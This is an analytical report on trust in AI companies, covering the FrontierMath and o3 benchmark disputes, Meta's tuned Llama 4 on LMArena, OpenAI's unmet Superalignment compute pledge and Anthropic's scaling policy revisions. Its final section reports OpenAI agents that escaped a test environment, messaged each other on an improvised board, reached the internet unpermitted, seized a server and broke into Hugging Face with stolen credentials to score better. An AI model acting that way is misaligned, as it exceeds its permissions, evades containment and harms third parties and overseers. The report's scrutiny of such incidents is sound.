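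The held-out set, Epoch's main check on OpenAI, was a weaker safeguard than Besiroglu had implied when apologising for Epoch's poor communication. He described it as unseen by OpenAI and wrote as if it already existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, had written on Reddit that Epoch was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. Epoch later confirmed that the set was unfinished and said OpenAI would receive these 50 problems too, without the solutions.

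### What Epoch AI's own tests found

*OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Epoch published its results for the released o3 on 18 April 2025. The model scored about 10%, well below the 25% OpenAI had announced. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* said this did not mean OpenAI had lied. The December figure probably came from a version that used more computing power than the one OpenAI sold, and OpenAI had published a lower-bound score alongside it. But most people remembered the 25%, which described a system they could not use. One commenter on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* was already weary after an earlier gap, when OpenAI reported 32% for the smaller o3-mini and Epoch reported 11%.

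Epoch AI later compared how OpenAI's models did on problems whose solutions OpenAI had and on problems whose solutions it lacked. Models trained on the solutions should do better on the first group. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tiers 1–3 are the original test, and Tier 4 is a harder set that OpenAI also paid for.

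| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, both models did worse on the problems OpenAI had, which is the opposite of what cheating would produce. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on those problems, a difference that Epoch called statistically insignificant. But with 53 problems, an unfair advantage would have to be worth about 21 points for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

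The comparison is therefore good evidence against wholesale memorisation but weak evidence against a modest advantage. It also can't rule out the commenters' main worry, that OpenAI used the problems to choose between versions of a model. A version chosen that way might simply be better at mathematics, which would raise its scores in both columns.

### The Llama 4 that people could not download

LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by popular vote. A user types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the user picks the better reply. The site turns the votes into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. On the usual Elo scale, a model that beats a rival 57% of the time scores about 50 points higher, so where scores are close, a style that pleases a few more voters in every hundred can lift a model several places. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot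 Arena*, Willison (2025) wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, a version tuned for conversation, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", ranked second on the LMArena leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that many people assumed it was the Maverick they could download, until they noticed that the public version lacked its expressive, emoji-filled replies.

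LMArena responded within days by releasing more than 2,000 of the contests, including the users' requests, the replies and the votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* noted that the experimental model's replies were consistently longer and more heavily formatted. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. LMArena then ranked the downloadable version, which placed below the older GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro (Wiggers, *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models*).

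Meta had partly disclosed the difference by putting "Experimental" in the model's name and mentioning the tuning in small print. LMArena shared the blame because it had seen the name and still ranked the model among products that people could use. It apologised and promised to change its rules to prevent further confusion, and by 27 May it had published an updated leaderboard policy.

Before then, the paper *The Leaderboard Illusion* had reported that Meta privately tested 27 models on LMArena in the month before the release. A company that tests many versions can choose the one with the luckiest score. If 27 versions were equally good and chance typically moved each score by 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high. LMArena replied that its policy was to publish scores only for released models. That policy would have kept the experimental Maverick off the leaderboard,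 but LMArena had not applied it.

### How the vouching body loses trust

A company that cites an outside test relies on the tester's reputation. When people learn that the company had undisclosed influence over the test, they stop believing the score and start to doubt everything else the tester publishes.

Forum writers criticized Epoch at least as sharply as they criticized OpenAI. One did not object to OpenAI's funding or its access to the solutions, but wrote that concealing them "just means people won't trust Epoch in the future". Others immediately asked whether OpenAI was also involved in a computer-use test that Epoch was developing. An Epoch employee said his best guess was that the test would stay private, but stressed that he was not making a commitment on Epoch's behalf.

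OpenAI had less trust to lose than Epoch, whose reputation rested on its independence. Eight months after the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, one commenter thought it had perhaps the worst reputation of any leading AI company. Other evaluators also risk losing trust when they depend on the companies they assess, as METR does for access to models.

Some reactions were milder. On the Lean community's forum for people who write computer-checked proofs (*Zulip Chat Archive*, 2025), Jason Rute called the affair a "huge mistake" but thought critics were being much too hard on Epoch. He pointed out that many older benchmarks were entirely public, so any company could have trained on them. The *Some lessons* post declared complete support for Epoch and said FrontierMath was still the best test of advanced mathematics.

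LMArena could repair some of the damage by publishing its data, because users would keep writing new requests to test models on. Epoch had to ask people to trust it again, because publishing its problems would have ruined the test.

### Whether Epoch AI recovered its standing

Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and access before they began work, and to disclose such arrangements publicly without being asked. Outsiders can't see what it tells contributors, but its public notices have become much more exact. The original FrontierMath announcement now has a conflict-of-interest statement below it, and Epoch's 2026 posts list how many problems and solutions OpenAI holds. Google paid for Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which disclosed the funding near the top and stated that Epoch had kept editorial control.

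Epoch also changed what its sponsor gets. OpenAI has all the problems in Tiers 1–3, though Epoch holds back some of the solutions. In Tier 4, Epoch withholds 20 problems from OpenAI entirely. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a further test, launched in July 2026, that Epoch developed independently and owns outright. No mathematician has solved its problems, so there are no answers to leak. Anyone can buy the programs that check proposed solutions, and Epoch disclosed that OpenAI was the only buyer so far.

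Major donors have kept funding Epoch AI. Its *Funders* page lists general support from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, of $4.1 million in April 2024, $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. The grants may cover different periods, but a funder that had lost confidence would be unlikely to have increased them. The increases are better evidence of trust than praise on a forum, because money was at stake.

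Researchers and reference sites rely on Epoch's scores too. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) republishes them with the notice about OpenAI. According to *AI co-mathematician* (2026), the developers of a Google system for mathematicians did not see the Tier 4 problems and let Epoch enter them and collect the answers. The system solved 23 of 48, a record. Epoch lists Google DeepMind as the client for this evaluation, so the company had a commercial reason to use a well-known test, but the record was useful to it only if readers believed Epoch.

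Epoch's competence has since come into question as well. In November 2024, it estimated that about one problem in 20 had an error. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that the June correction addressed errors in 42%. This was a much larger fault in the test itself than anyone had alleged in 2025, but Epoch announced it before completing the review and kept the old version available for comparison.

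Epoch has largely recovered its standing with funders, AI companies and people who use its data, but the o3 result has not fully recovered its credibility. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning in AI, still described the result as "somewhat controversial" because of the funding. There is less evidence on whether Epoch has regained the trust of the safety-minded contributors who felt deceived. Epoch describes itself as neutral on whether AI progress is good and accepts that some of its work may speed up that progress. Besiroglu, who made the apology, has left to help lead Mechanize, a company that builds training data and benchmarks for AI developers.

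## Safety commitments that were weakened or dropped

The promises behind safety reports were loose enough that a company could publish late without clearly breaking them. In 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic also made more exact promises. OpenAI said how much computing power it would give to research on controlling very powerful AI, and Anthropic said under what conditions it would stop training new models. People familiar with OpenAI's research said the company never delivered the promised computing power, though it did not announce a change of plan. Anthropic edited its promises in 2025 with little publicity, then openly withdrew the main one in February 2026.

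### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. The company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years.

OpenAI did not specify whether the team would get the promised fifth of its computing power every year, or whether the company could spread that amount over four years or leave most of it until the end. The fifth was also based on the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023. If the company's computing power had then tripled every year (a hypothetical rate), a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been less than 1% of the total by July 2026.

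In May 2024, Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the work of OpenAI's Superalignment team, who said the team had never come close to receiving the 20% of computing power it was promised and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. When Jan Leike, the team's co-leader, resigned that month, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year after announcing it, and gave its work to other groups.

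On the loosest reading of its computing pledge, OpenAI still had three years to fulfill it when it closed the Superalignment team. But outsiders had no figures to check, and they learned of the shortfall only because people who needed the computing power left and talked about it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) published its safety commitments in detail, which makes later changes easier to trace. Version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 19 September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level paired a degree of danger with the precautions it required. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse would need ASL-3 precautions, including security that criminals would be unlikely to defeat.

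Anthropic committed, in bold type, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models outgrew its precautions. It also promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model, so that it would always know where the next limit was. In a footnote, it said that to avoid a "race to the bottom", it would not use the dangers of other companies' models to excuse those of its own.

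Anthropic presented the pause as its own obligation. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for responsible scaling policies (RSPs), the company said it was "unilaterally adopting" its RSP and called the pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) allowed for amendments and had an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic made the exception much wider in version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

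The wider exception was in a footnote to item 7.1.7, on policy changes. It applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little risk, so "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

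The 2024 rewrite also replaced many specific requirements with a general duty to argue that the safeguards were adequate. The post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accepted that nobody could specify every safeguard years in advance. But it objected that the policy did little to constrain Anthropic, because the chief executive and one other officer would judge the arguments. It suggested strong outside auditing.

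### Two edits before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them. Two recent edits to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy affected what the release required.

Anthropic made the first edit on 31 March, when it dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance. It explained in the changelog for version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that dangerous abilities do not naturally come in neat levels, so the promise added needless complexity. Instead, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

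On release day, an Anthropic spokesperson answered a question about the missing ASL-4 definitions by calling the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointing to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic's changelog, however, records the decision under March 2025. The company later added that its current policy did define the abilities that would call for ASL-4. This was true, but the 2023 promise had also covered tests to give early warning of those abilities. The policy then in force also left the ASL-4 safeguards for "a future update".

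The second edit took effect on 14 May, eight days before the release. ASL-3 security had to protect a model's weights from theft by most attackers, including Anthropic's own employees. Before the edit, the policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) excluded every "sophisticated" insider, defined as anyone who had lasting access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access.

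The day after the release, Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had quietly lowered its standard at the last minute (*Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, 2025). He pointed out that outsiders did not know how many employees could get such access. If most technical staff could, the change was large, because criminals often break into a company through an employee's account.

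Anthropic's reason was that Opus 4's main danger was helping amateurs make biological weapons. That danger grows when many people can use the model without safeguards, and a jailbreak that works for everyone is more likely to cause this than theft by one employee. Greenblatt had some sympathy with this argument. But the same security standard would also have to protect later models that could do a junior AI researcher's work, and a rival would have much more reason to steal those models.

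Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic had not met the old standard when it decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protection. He listed innocent explanations too, such as temporary security measures that were too burdensome to keep up. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right. If Anthropic had made the same edit six months earlier, nobody would have had much reason to suspect it of adjusting the rule to fit the model.

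Anthropic recorded both edits in public changelogs and, for the second, posted a marked-up copy showing the changed words, so calling the edits quiet is only partly fair. Greenblatt praised Anthropic for keeping this record and thought other companies' policies were mostly worse. But Anthropic's public version history (2026) is less complete than the changelogs. Its entry for March 2025 reports the new promise to reconsider the thresholds but omits the old promise it replaced. The entry for May calls the security change "a minor revision". Readers who relied on these summaries would have missed the first change and had little reason to look into the second.

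### What changed in version 3

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite. The table compares it with the previous version.

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The basic promise | No training or deployment of potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that "keep risks below acceptable levels" | Recommendations for the whole industry, but "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
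| If safeguards fall short | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | Delay promised in only two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
| If a competitor is careless | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | No exception needed, since Anthropic no longer promises the stricter safeguards |
| Protection of the most dangerous models from theft by states | Required, with details to follow | Recommended to the industry |
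| Reports to the public | Summaries of tests and safeguards when Anthropic deploys a model | Risk Reports every three to six months, which also cover some internal models |
| Future safety work | Plans for tests and safeguards | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress" |

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards but weakened its promises about future models, mainly because of competition. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. This had not happened yet, but Anthropic thought it likely enough to prepare for.

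The old escape clause already covered part of this problem, so a useful comparison is what each version required if Anthropic built one of the most dangerous kinds of model without the matching safeguards.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None will soon have such a model | Pause | Delay for as long as Anthropic has a significant lead |
| All that have one, or soon will, have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards match theirs |
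| One has or is about to have one without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards | Anthropic may continue |
| It cannot tell | Pause | Anthropic may continue |

The last row describes the biggest change. The old policy required Anthropic to have a reason to continue, whereas the new one requires it to stop only if it has strong evidence about its competitors. Anthropic warned that it would often not know enough to tell which situation applied.

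If Anthropic justifies a decision to continue largely by pointing to risks from other companies, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, must approve the Risk Report. The report must also compare Anthropic with its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers an extremely capable model and Anthropic has removed information that a safety researcher would need.

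Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a second reason for it. He had helped develop the idea of such policies with METR in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a large personal stake in the company. Karnofsky argued that the old policy gave staff a motive to underrate their models. Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that a model would cross the next thresholds within two years. The company would then have needed protection against government-backed thieves, which he thought it could achieve in that time only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting its business almost as severely. Staff who concluded that a model had crossed those thresholds would therefore have forced the company into one or the other.

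A statement from Anthropic earlier that month made the worry plausible. On 10 February, the company wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. A company in that position is judging a close case in which one answer would seriously harm its interests.

Karnofsky still credited the old policy with getting many departments to work together on safeguards against people who try to trick Claude into helping with weapons. He thought this goal had worked because it was difficult but achievable, and the Roadmap was an attempt to set more goals of that kind.

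By 2 April, Anthropic had met two of the Roadmap's goals by launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how keeping different data could improve its safeguards. Launching research is much easier than producing a secure system, so meeting these goals was only modest evidence that the Roadmap would work as well as the old requirements had. Anthropic replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for their results.

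### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Oliver Habryka, who had exposed Anthropic's severance agreements in 2024, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) bound the company to the mast, meaning that Anthropic would have to keep its commitments even if it later wanted to abandon them. Some employees also told him that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from government-backed hackers.

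These conversations were private, but Habryka also gave a public example. In 2023, a critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would actually pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic had evidently not read the policy. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), reproduces parts of the exchange and treats Hubinger's reply as an attack on people who doubted that the policy was a real commitment.

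Hubinger answered in 2026 that he had described where the lines were and had never claimed that they would stay there. He said he had always expected such policies to work mainly by turning into regulation, which now looked very unlikely, and he agreed that people should expect less of them. Habryka replied that the policy had left out the most important condition, which was whether Anthropic's leaders would still want to pause when the time came. He argued that they had not committed to anything if they could change the rule whenever it became inconvenient.

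Hubinger's defence fits the narrow question he was answering in 2023. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, also thought that critics had taken the quotation out of context. But he conceded that much of the original policy, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they proved to be. He called this "pretty poor judgement" and included himself among those at fault.

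Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, and wished the first version had not given that impression. But he denied that the rewrite betrayed the policy's purpose. He said that a voluntary pause had never been one of his main aims, that METR had suggested escape clauses from the start, and that he had expected a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically. Habryka agreed that Karnofsky himself had been consistent, but objected to what other employees had said.

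Karnofsky said there was probably some truth in the charge that people had chosen careers because of the promise, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what to whom, and who had made important plans as a result. Some of the best evidence comes from Thomas, who wrote that the RSP had "definitely played some role" in attracting safety-minded staff. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, said that people had also relied on the commitments to argue for voluntary rules at a time when governments were more willing to consider strict ones. Thomas doubted this, because he thought the policies had been meant to make regulation easier.

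Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME, "I don't think we're making any kind of U-turn." Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, was more forthcoming and wrote that the company had misjudged how favourable politics and cooperation would be by 2026. Bowman was describing a failure of competence, a bad forecast made in good faith, while Habryka described a failure of integrity because Anthropic had gained from letting people think the promise was firmer than it was.

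The written record supports Habryka up to October 2024. The first policy used bold type and had a footnote rejecting competitors' behaviour as an excuse, so readers had good reason to think that Anthropic had promised to pause whatever others did. Anthropic's statement on the British government's plans would have strengthened that belief. After October 2024, a careful reader could have found the escape clause, but Anthropic put it in a footnote near the end and still introduced the policy as a "public commitment". Anthropic followed its own procedure for amending the policy, but few people would care about a promise to pause if they understood that it would lapse as soon as the company's leaders thought pausing unwise.

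Mowshowitz counted the rewrite as a broken promise, though he thanked Anthropic for admitting to it in advance and thought this showed more integrity than quietly breaking the policy later. He wanted Anthropic's staff to stop using the word "committed" about their plans and suggested "intending" instead. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it. He did not want the company to pause merely because it had once said it would, but he thought people should hold it to account for having published the policy.

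### The earlier dispute over pushing the frontier

The argument was especially bitter because many of the same people thought they had been through it before. In Anthropic's first years, members of the safety community understood that it would not "push the frontier", meaning that it would build models strong enough for useful safety research but no better than the best AI already available. This mattered to people who feared that Anthropic would add another competitor to the AI race.

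Ruben Bloom, who works on LessWrong, recalled that Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company "commits to not push the frontier", as a reason to worry less about it. Mowshowitz had the same impression and said that many people heard similar assurances. Habryka acknowledged that most of the evidence for these assurances is private, but said he had "great receipts" for the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

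Anthropic's published statements were more guarded. In its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company wrote that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It also said that it had kept the first version of Claude for safety research in 2022 and released it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The essay described cautious past behaviour and a general aim, but did not promise that Anthropic would stay behind the best public models.

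In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and reported that it beat its competitors on most common tests. Some people complained that Anthropic had broken a promise not to advance the frontier. Employees disputed that it had made such a promise or that it had advanced the frontier. By April 2026, Mowshowitz considered Claude clearly the frontier, and Anthropic had stopped hinting otherwise. In the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company wrote that since its founding it had recognised the importance of addressing risks "as we push the boundaries of AI capability".

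Nobody can establish exactly what Anthropic's staff promised without a written record. The evidence better supports the weaker charge that Anthropic knew or should have known what many supporters believed and did little to correct them. Thomas thought talk of not pushing the frontier had drawn safety-minded people to the company more than the RSP had.

The two disputes are connected. When Habryka pressed Anthropic employees about the frontier, they told him to disregard vague assurances and hold the company to the RSP, because that was an explicit commitment. Bloom also remembered the RSP replacing those assurances as the main reason to trust Anthropic. The 2026 rewrite therefore damaged trust among people like them more than a first disappointment would have, because it withdrew the commitment that staff had offered as a replacement.

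### Why two GovAI researchers became more positive

Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 because they thought dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, while a Risk Report that admitted high risk and argued for going ahead would attract much less attention. A real pause could also have persuaded governments that the danger was serious.

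They became more positive after comparing the options Anthropic would have if it could not develop the required safeguards in time. It could pause and, in its own view, lose its influence on safety. It could formally keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to claim that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something else. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

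Anthropic's commitments also counted in its favour. Its Risk Reports cover internal models, which can be dangerous before any customer uses them. Williams and Freund knew of no other leading company that gave such structured explanations of its decisions to proceed. Anthropic had also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard if it could do so at a similar cost.

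They still objected that Anthropic would set its own goals, judge its own progress and choose what to remove from its reports. In their view, it could have promised a minimum budget or number of staff for the Roadmap, which would have cost it fairly little. They also argued that if only regulation can solve the problem of competition, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. And they worried that some of the eleven other companies with similar policies would weaken their commitments too, but without publishing similar reports.

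Whether they prefer the third option depends on their prediction that Anthropic would not have paused. Someone who thought the old promise had even a one-in-five chance of stopping a dangerous model could reasonably want to keep it, since the new reports cannot stop one. Mowshowitz shared their low expectations, but he promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for long at a significant cost to itself.

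### What advance notice protects

Anthropic announced the change before it had a model that the old rule would have stopped, which let people judge the new rule on its merits. In May 2025 they could not do this, because Anthropic introduced the narrower security standard eight days before the model it applied to. The announcement also meant that an engineer considering a job at Anthropic in March 2026, or a legislator wondering whether companies would restrain themselves, could base their judgment on what the company actually intended.

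The notice came too late for people who had already acted on the promise to pause, such as anyone who joined in 2023 because of it. Insiders also learned of the possible change much earlier than outsiders. Thomas recalled that early discussion of something like version 3 was widely available to staff by January 2025, and Karnofsky began pressing for the change that February. Anthropic then published two more versions of the old policy, both of which kept the promise to pause. For about a year, applicants were reading a promise that some of their future colleagues were working to remove. A company can't announce every draft, though, and Mowshowitz confirmed that the board approved version 3 only shortly before it came out.

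Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy on the day it took effect, so outsiders had no time to object beforehand. The old policy had required Anthropic to publish any new version before the changes took effect. Version 3.0 requires publication "prior to or on" that date, which explicitly allows same-day changes. A fixed delay of a few months, with an exception for emergencies, would give employees, evaluators and governments a chance to respond while the old commitments still applied.

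Anthropic has kept revising the policy, and the changes have gone in different directions. In April 2026, it clarified the threshold at which an outside review of a Risk Report becomes compulsory. AI must double the overall rate of progress in AI, and doubling researchers' productivity is not enough. Anthropic described this as a clearer statement of what it had always meant, but the reading it ruled out would probably have triggered a review sooner, since progress also depends on computing power. Late that month, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. By 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4.

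Giving notice of a change also does not settle how reliable the next promise will be. Karnofsky rejected the idea that Anthropic could revise its policy at any time, since this revision had taken a year of hard work, and he wanted future ones to be somewhat easier. That effort makes a promise somewhat harder to drop, because a company will not go through it for a small gain. But the pause was meant for a moment when stopping might make Anthropic lose its place among the leading developers, and a year of internal argument is minor compared with that loss. The same procedure governs the Risk Reports, so Anthropic's leaders could withdraw them too, with the board's approval and a notice published the same day.

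## How fast companies reported incidents with their own AI agents

A company has less control over when its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, break into somebody else's systems than over when it announces a new safety policy. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face, and OpenAI told the public ten days after the break-in began. Anthropic then searched its own records and found break-ins it had missed for months.

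These reporting lags include both the time a company takes to notice what its agents have done and the time it then takes to tell anyone. Slow detection usually looks like a failure of competence, since it suggests that nobody was watching closely enough, while slow disclosure raises doubts about the company's integrity. The distinction is less clear when some employees know about a problem but the people who could act on it do not, as happened at OpenAI.

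### From the break-in to the announcement

OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents escaped from the test environment and got into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July to try to score better on the test. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. By then it had stopped the attack and knew that an AI agent had carried it out, but not which model the agent used or who was running it. It reported the attack to law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

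OpenAI gave its account in a technical report on 26 August. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted it to unusual activity in its research network. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked some because the attacker had used them. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) called this his favourite detail because it was how OpenAI discovered that the attacker was its own software.

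OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible for the break-in. It had noticed the break-in nine days after it began and told the public one day later. One day is fast, but OpenAI had little choice by then, because Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation and would probably have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway.

The announcement also made OpenAI look more watchful than it had been. After describing the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which could easily lead a reader to conclude that OpenAI had caught its agents attacking Hugging Face. According to the August report, the alert of 19 July concerned a separate set of actions against OpenAI's own network, and the company linked them to the break-in only with Hugging Face's help. OpenAI did credit Hugging Face with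 detecting and stopping the attack on its side.

### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since May. The table shows what they saw and how long OpenAI took to make it public.

| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI | When OpenAI disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | 26 August |
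| 27 June | An alert led responders to the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop | 26 August |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software server, and took it offline | 5 August |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face | 21 July |

After the discovery on 5 July, OpenAI changed its access controls and told the server software's maker about a flaw the agents had used. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and said it was still reviewing the practices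 that had shaped its decisions.

OpenAI employees saw the behaviour that led to the July attack on Hugging Face about seven weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI also found that, in May, agents in other research had used Hugging Face users' exposed credentials. It had no evidence of a link between the 26 May incident and the July attack, and it is unclear when it learned of the earlier activity.

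OpenAI said that senior people had not known something that others in the company knew, as it had said about the exit agreements in 2024. The explanation is easier to believe this time, because leaders who understood the danger would have had little reason to restart the tests after two days. It also implies that the failure was partly due to poor communication inside the company, which better monitoring software would not have fixed.

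OpenAI's silence about what it found on 5 July is harder to defend. That day, its responders discovered that agents had taken over a server in its test environment. Yet when OpenAI announced the later incident on 21 July, it said its tests ran in "a highly isolated environment". The company may not yet have worked out how the two episodes were related, but it could still have mentioned the earlier one. Outsiders learned that July's escape was not the first only fifteen days after the announcement.

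### What outsiders demanded and what OpenAI released

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that OpenAI had not said what data the agents had accessed or how long they had been inside Hugging Face's systems before anyone noticed. At a media event on 23 July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the incident and said the company was still investigating.

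The next day, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted "far more details" so that others could learn from the case, and more openness about how companies use AI internally. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, asked for a detailed transcript and wanted to know whether the agent in charge had known about the hacking and how it had justified it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research posted a list of 13 points to explore, including whether the two models had colluded. OpenAI replied that it would publish a technical report when its review was complete, but gave no date.

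Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had said on the day of the announcement that he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. By 25 July, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026), he had met OpenAI's executives and asked them to release the details for others in the industry to study. He also wanted $100 million worth of computing power to help build defences against such attacks. OpenAI responded on X on 25 July that its review was continuing.

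On 28 July, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original statement. It named the software whose flaw the agents had exploited and said that they had used four accounts on four other services. It also corrected its earlier description of one of the models as "pre-release", which had suggested that a dangerous product was about to go on sale. OpenAI now said that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. The update did not mention Delangue's $100 million, although OpenAI had already given Hugging Face access to a programme for security work.

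Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted this update with the 23-page account Hugging Face published at about the same time. Hugging Face gave the exact dates of the attack, whereas OpenAI had still not said when it realised that its own models were responsible. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had contributed to Hugging Face's account and still had its own network to investigate. But OpenAI was telling the public less than the company its agents had harmed.

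OpenAI supplied many of the missing dates in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. It traced the behaviour back to May and described how the agents had exchanged messages, which Reuters' unnamed sources had already partly revealed. Willison thought the talk fully described what had happened inside OpenAI, but the public did not learn until three weeks later that staff had let a test continue after the June alert.

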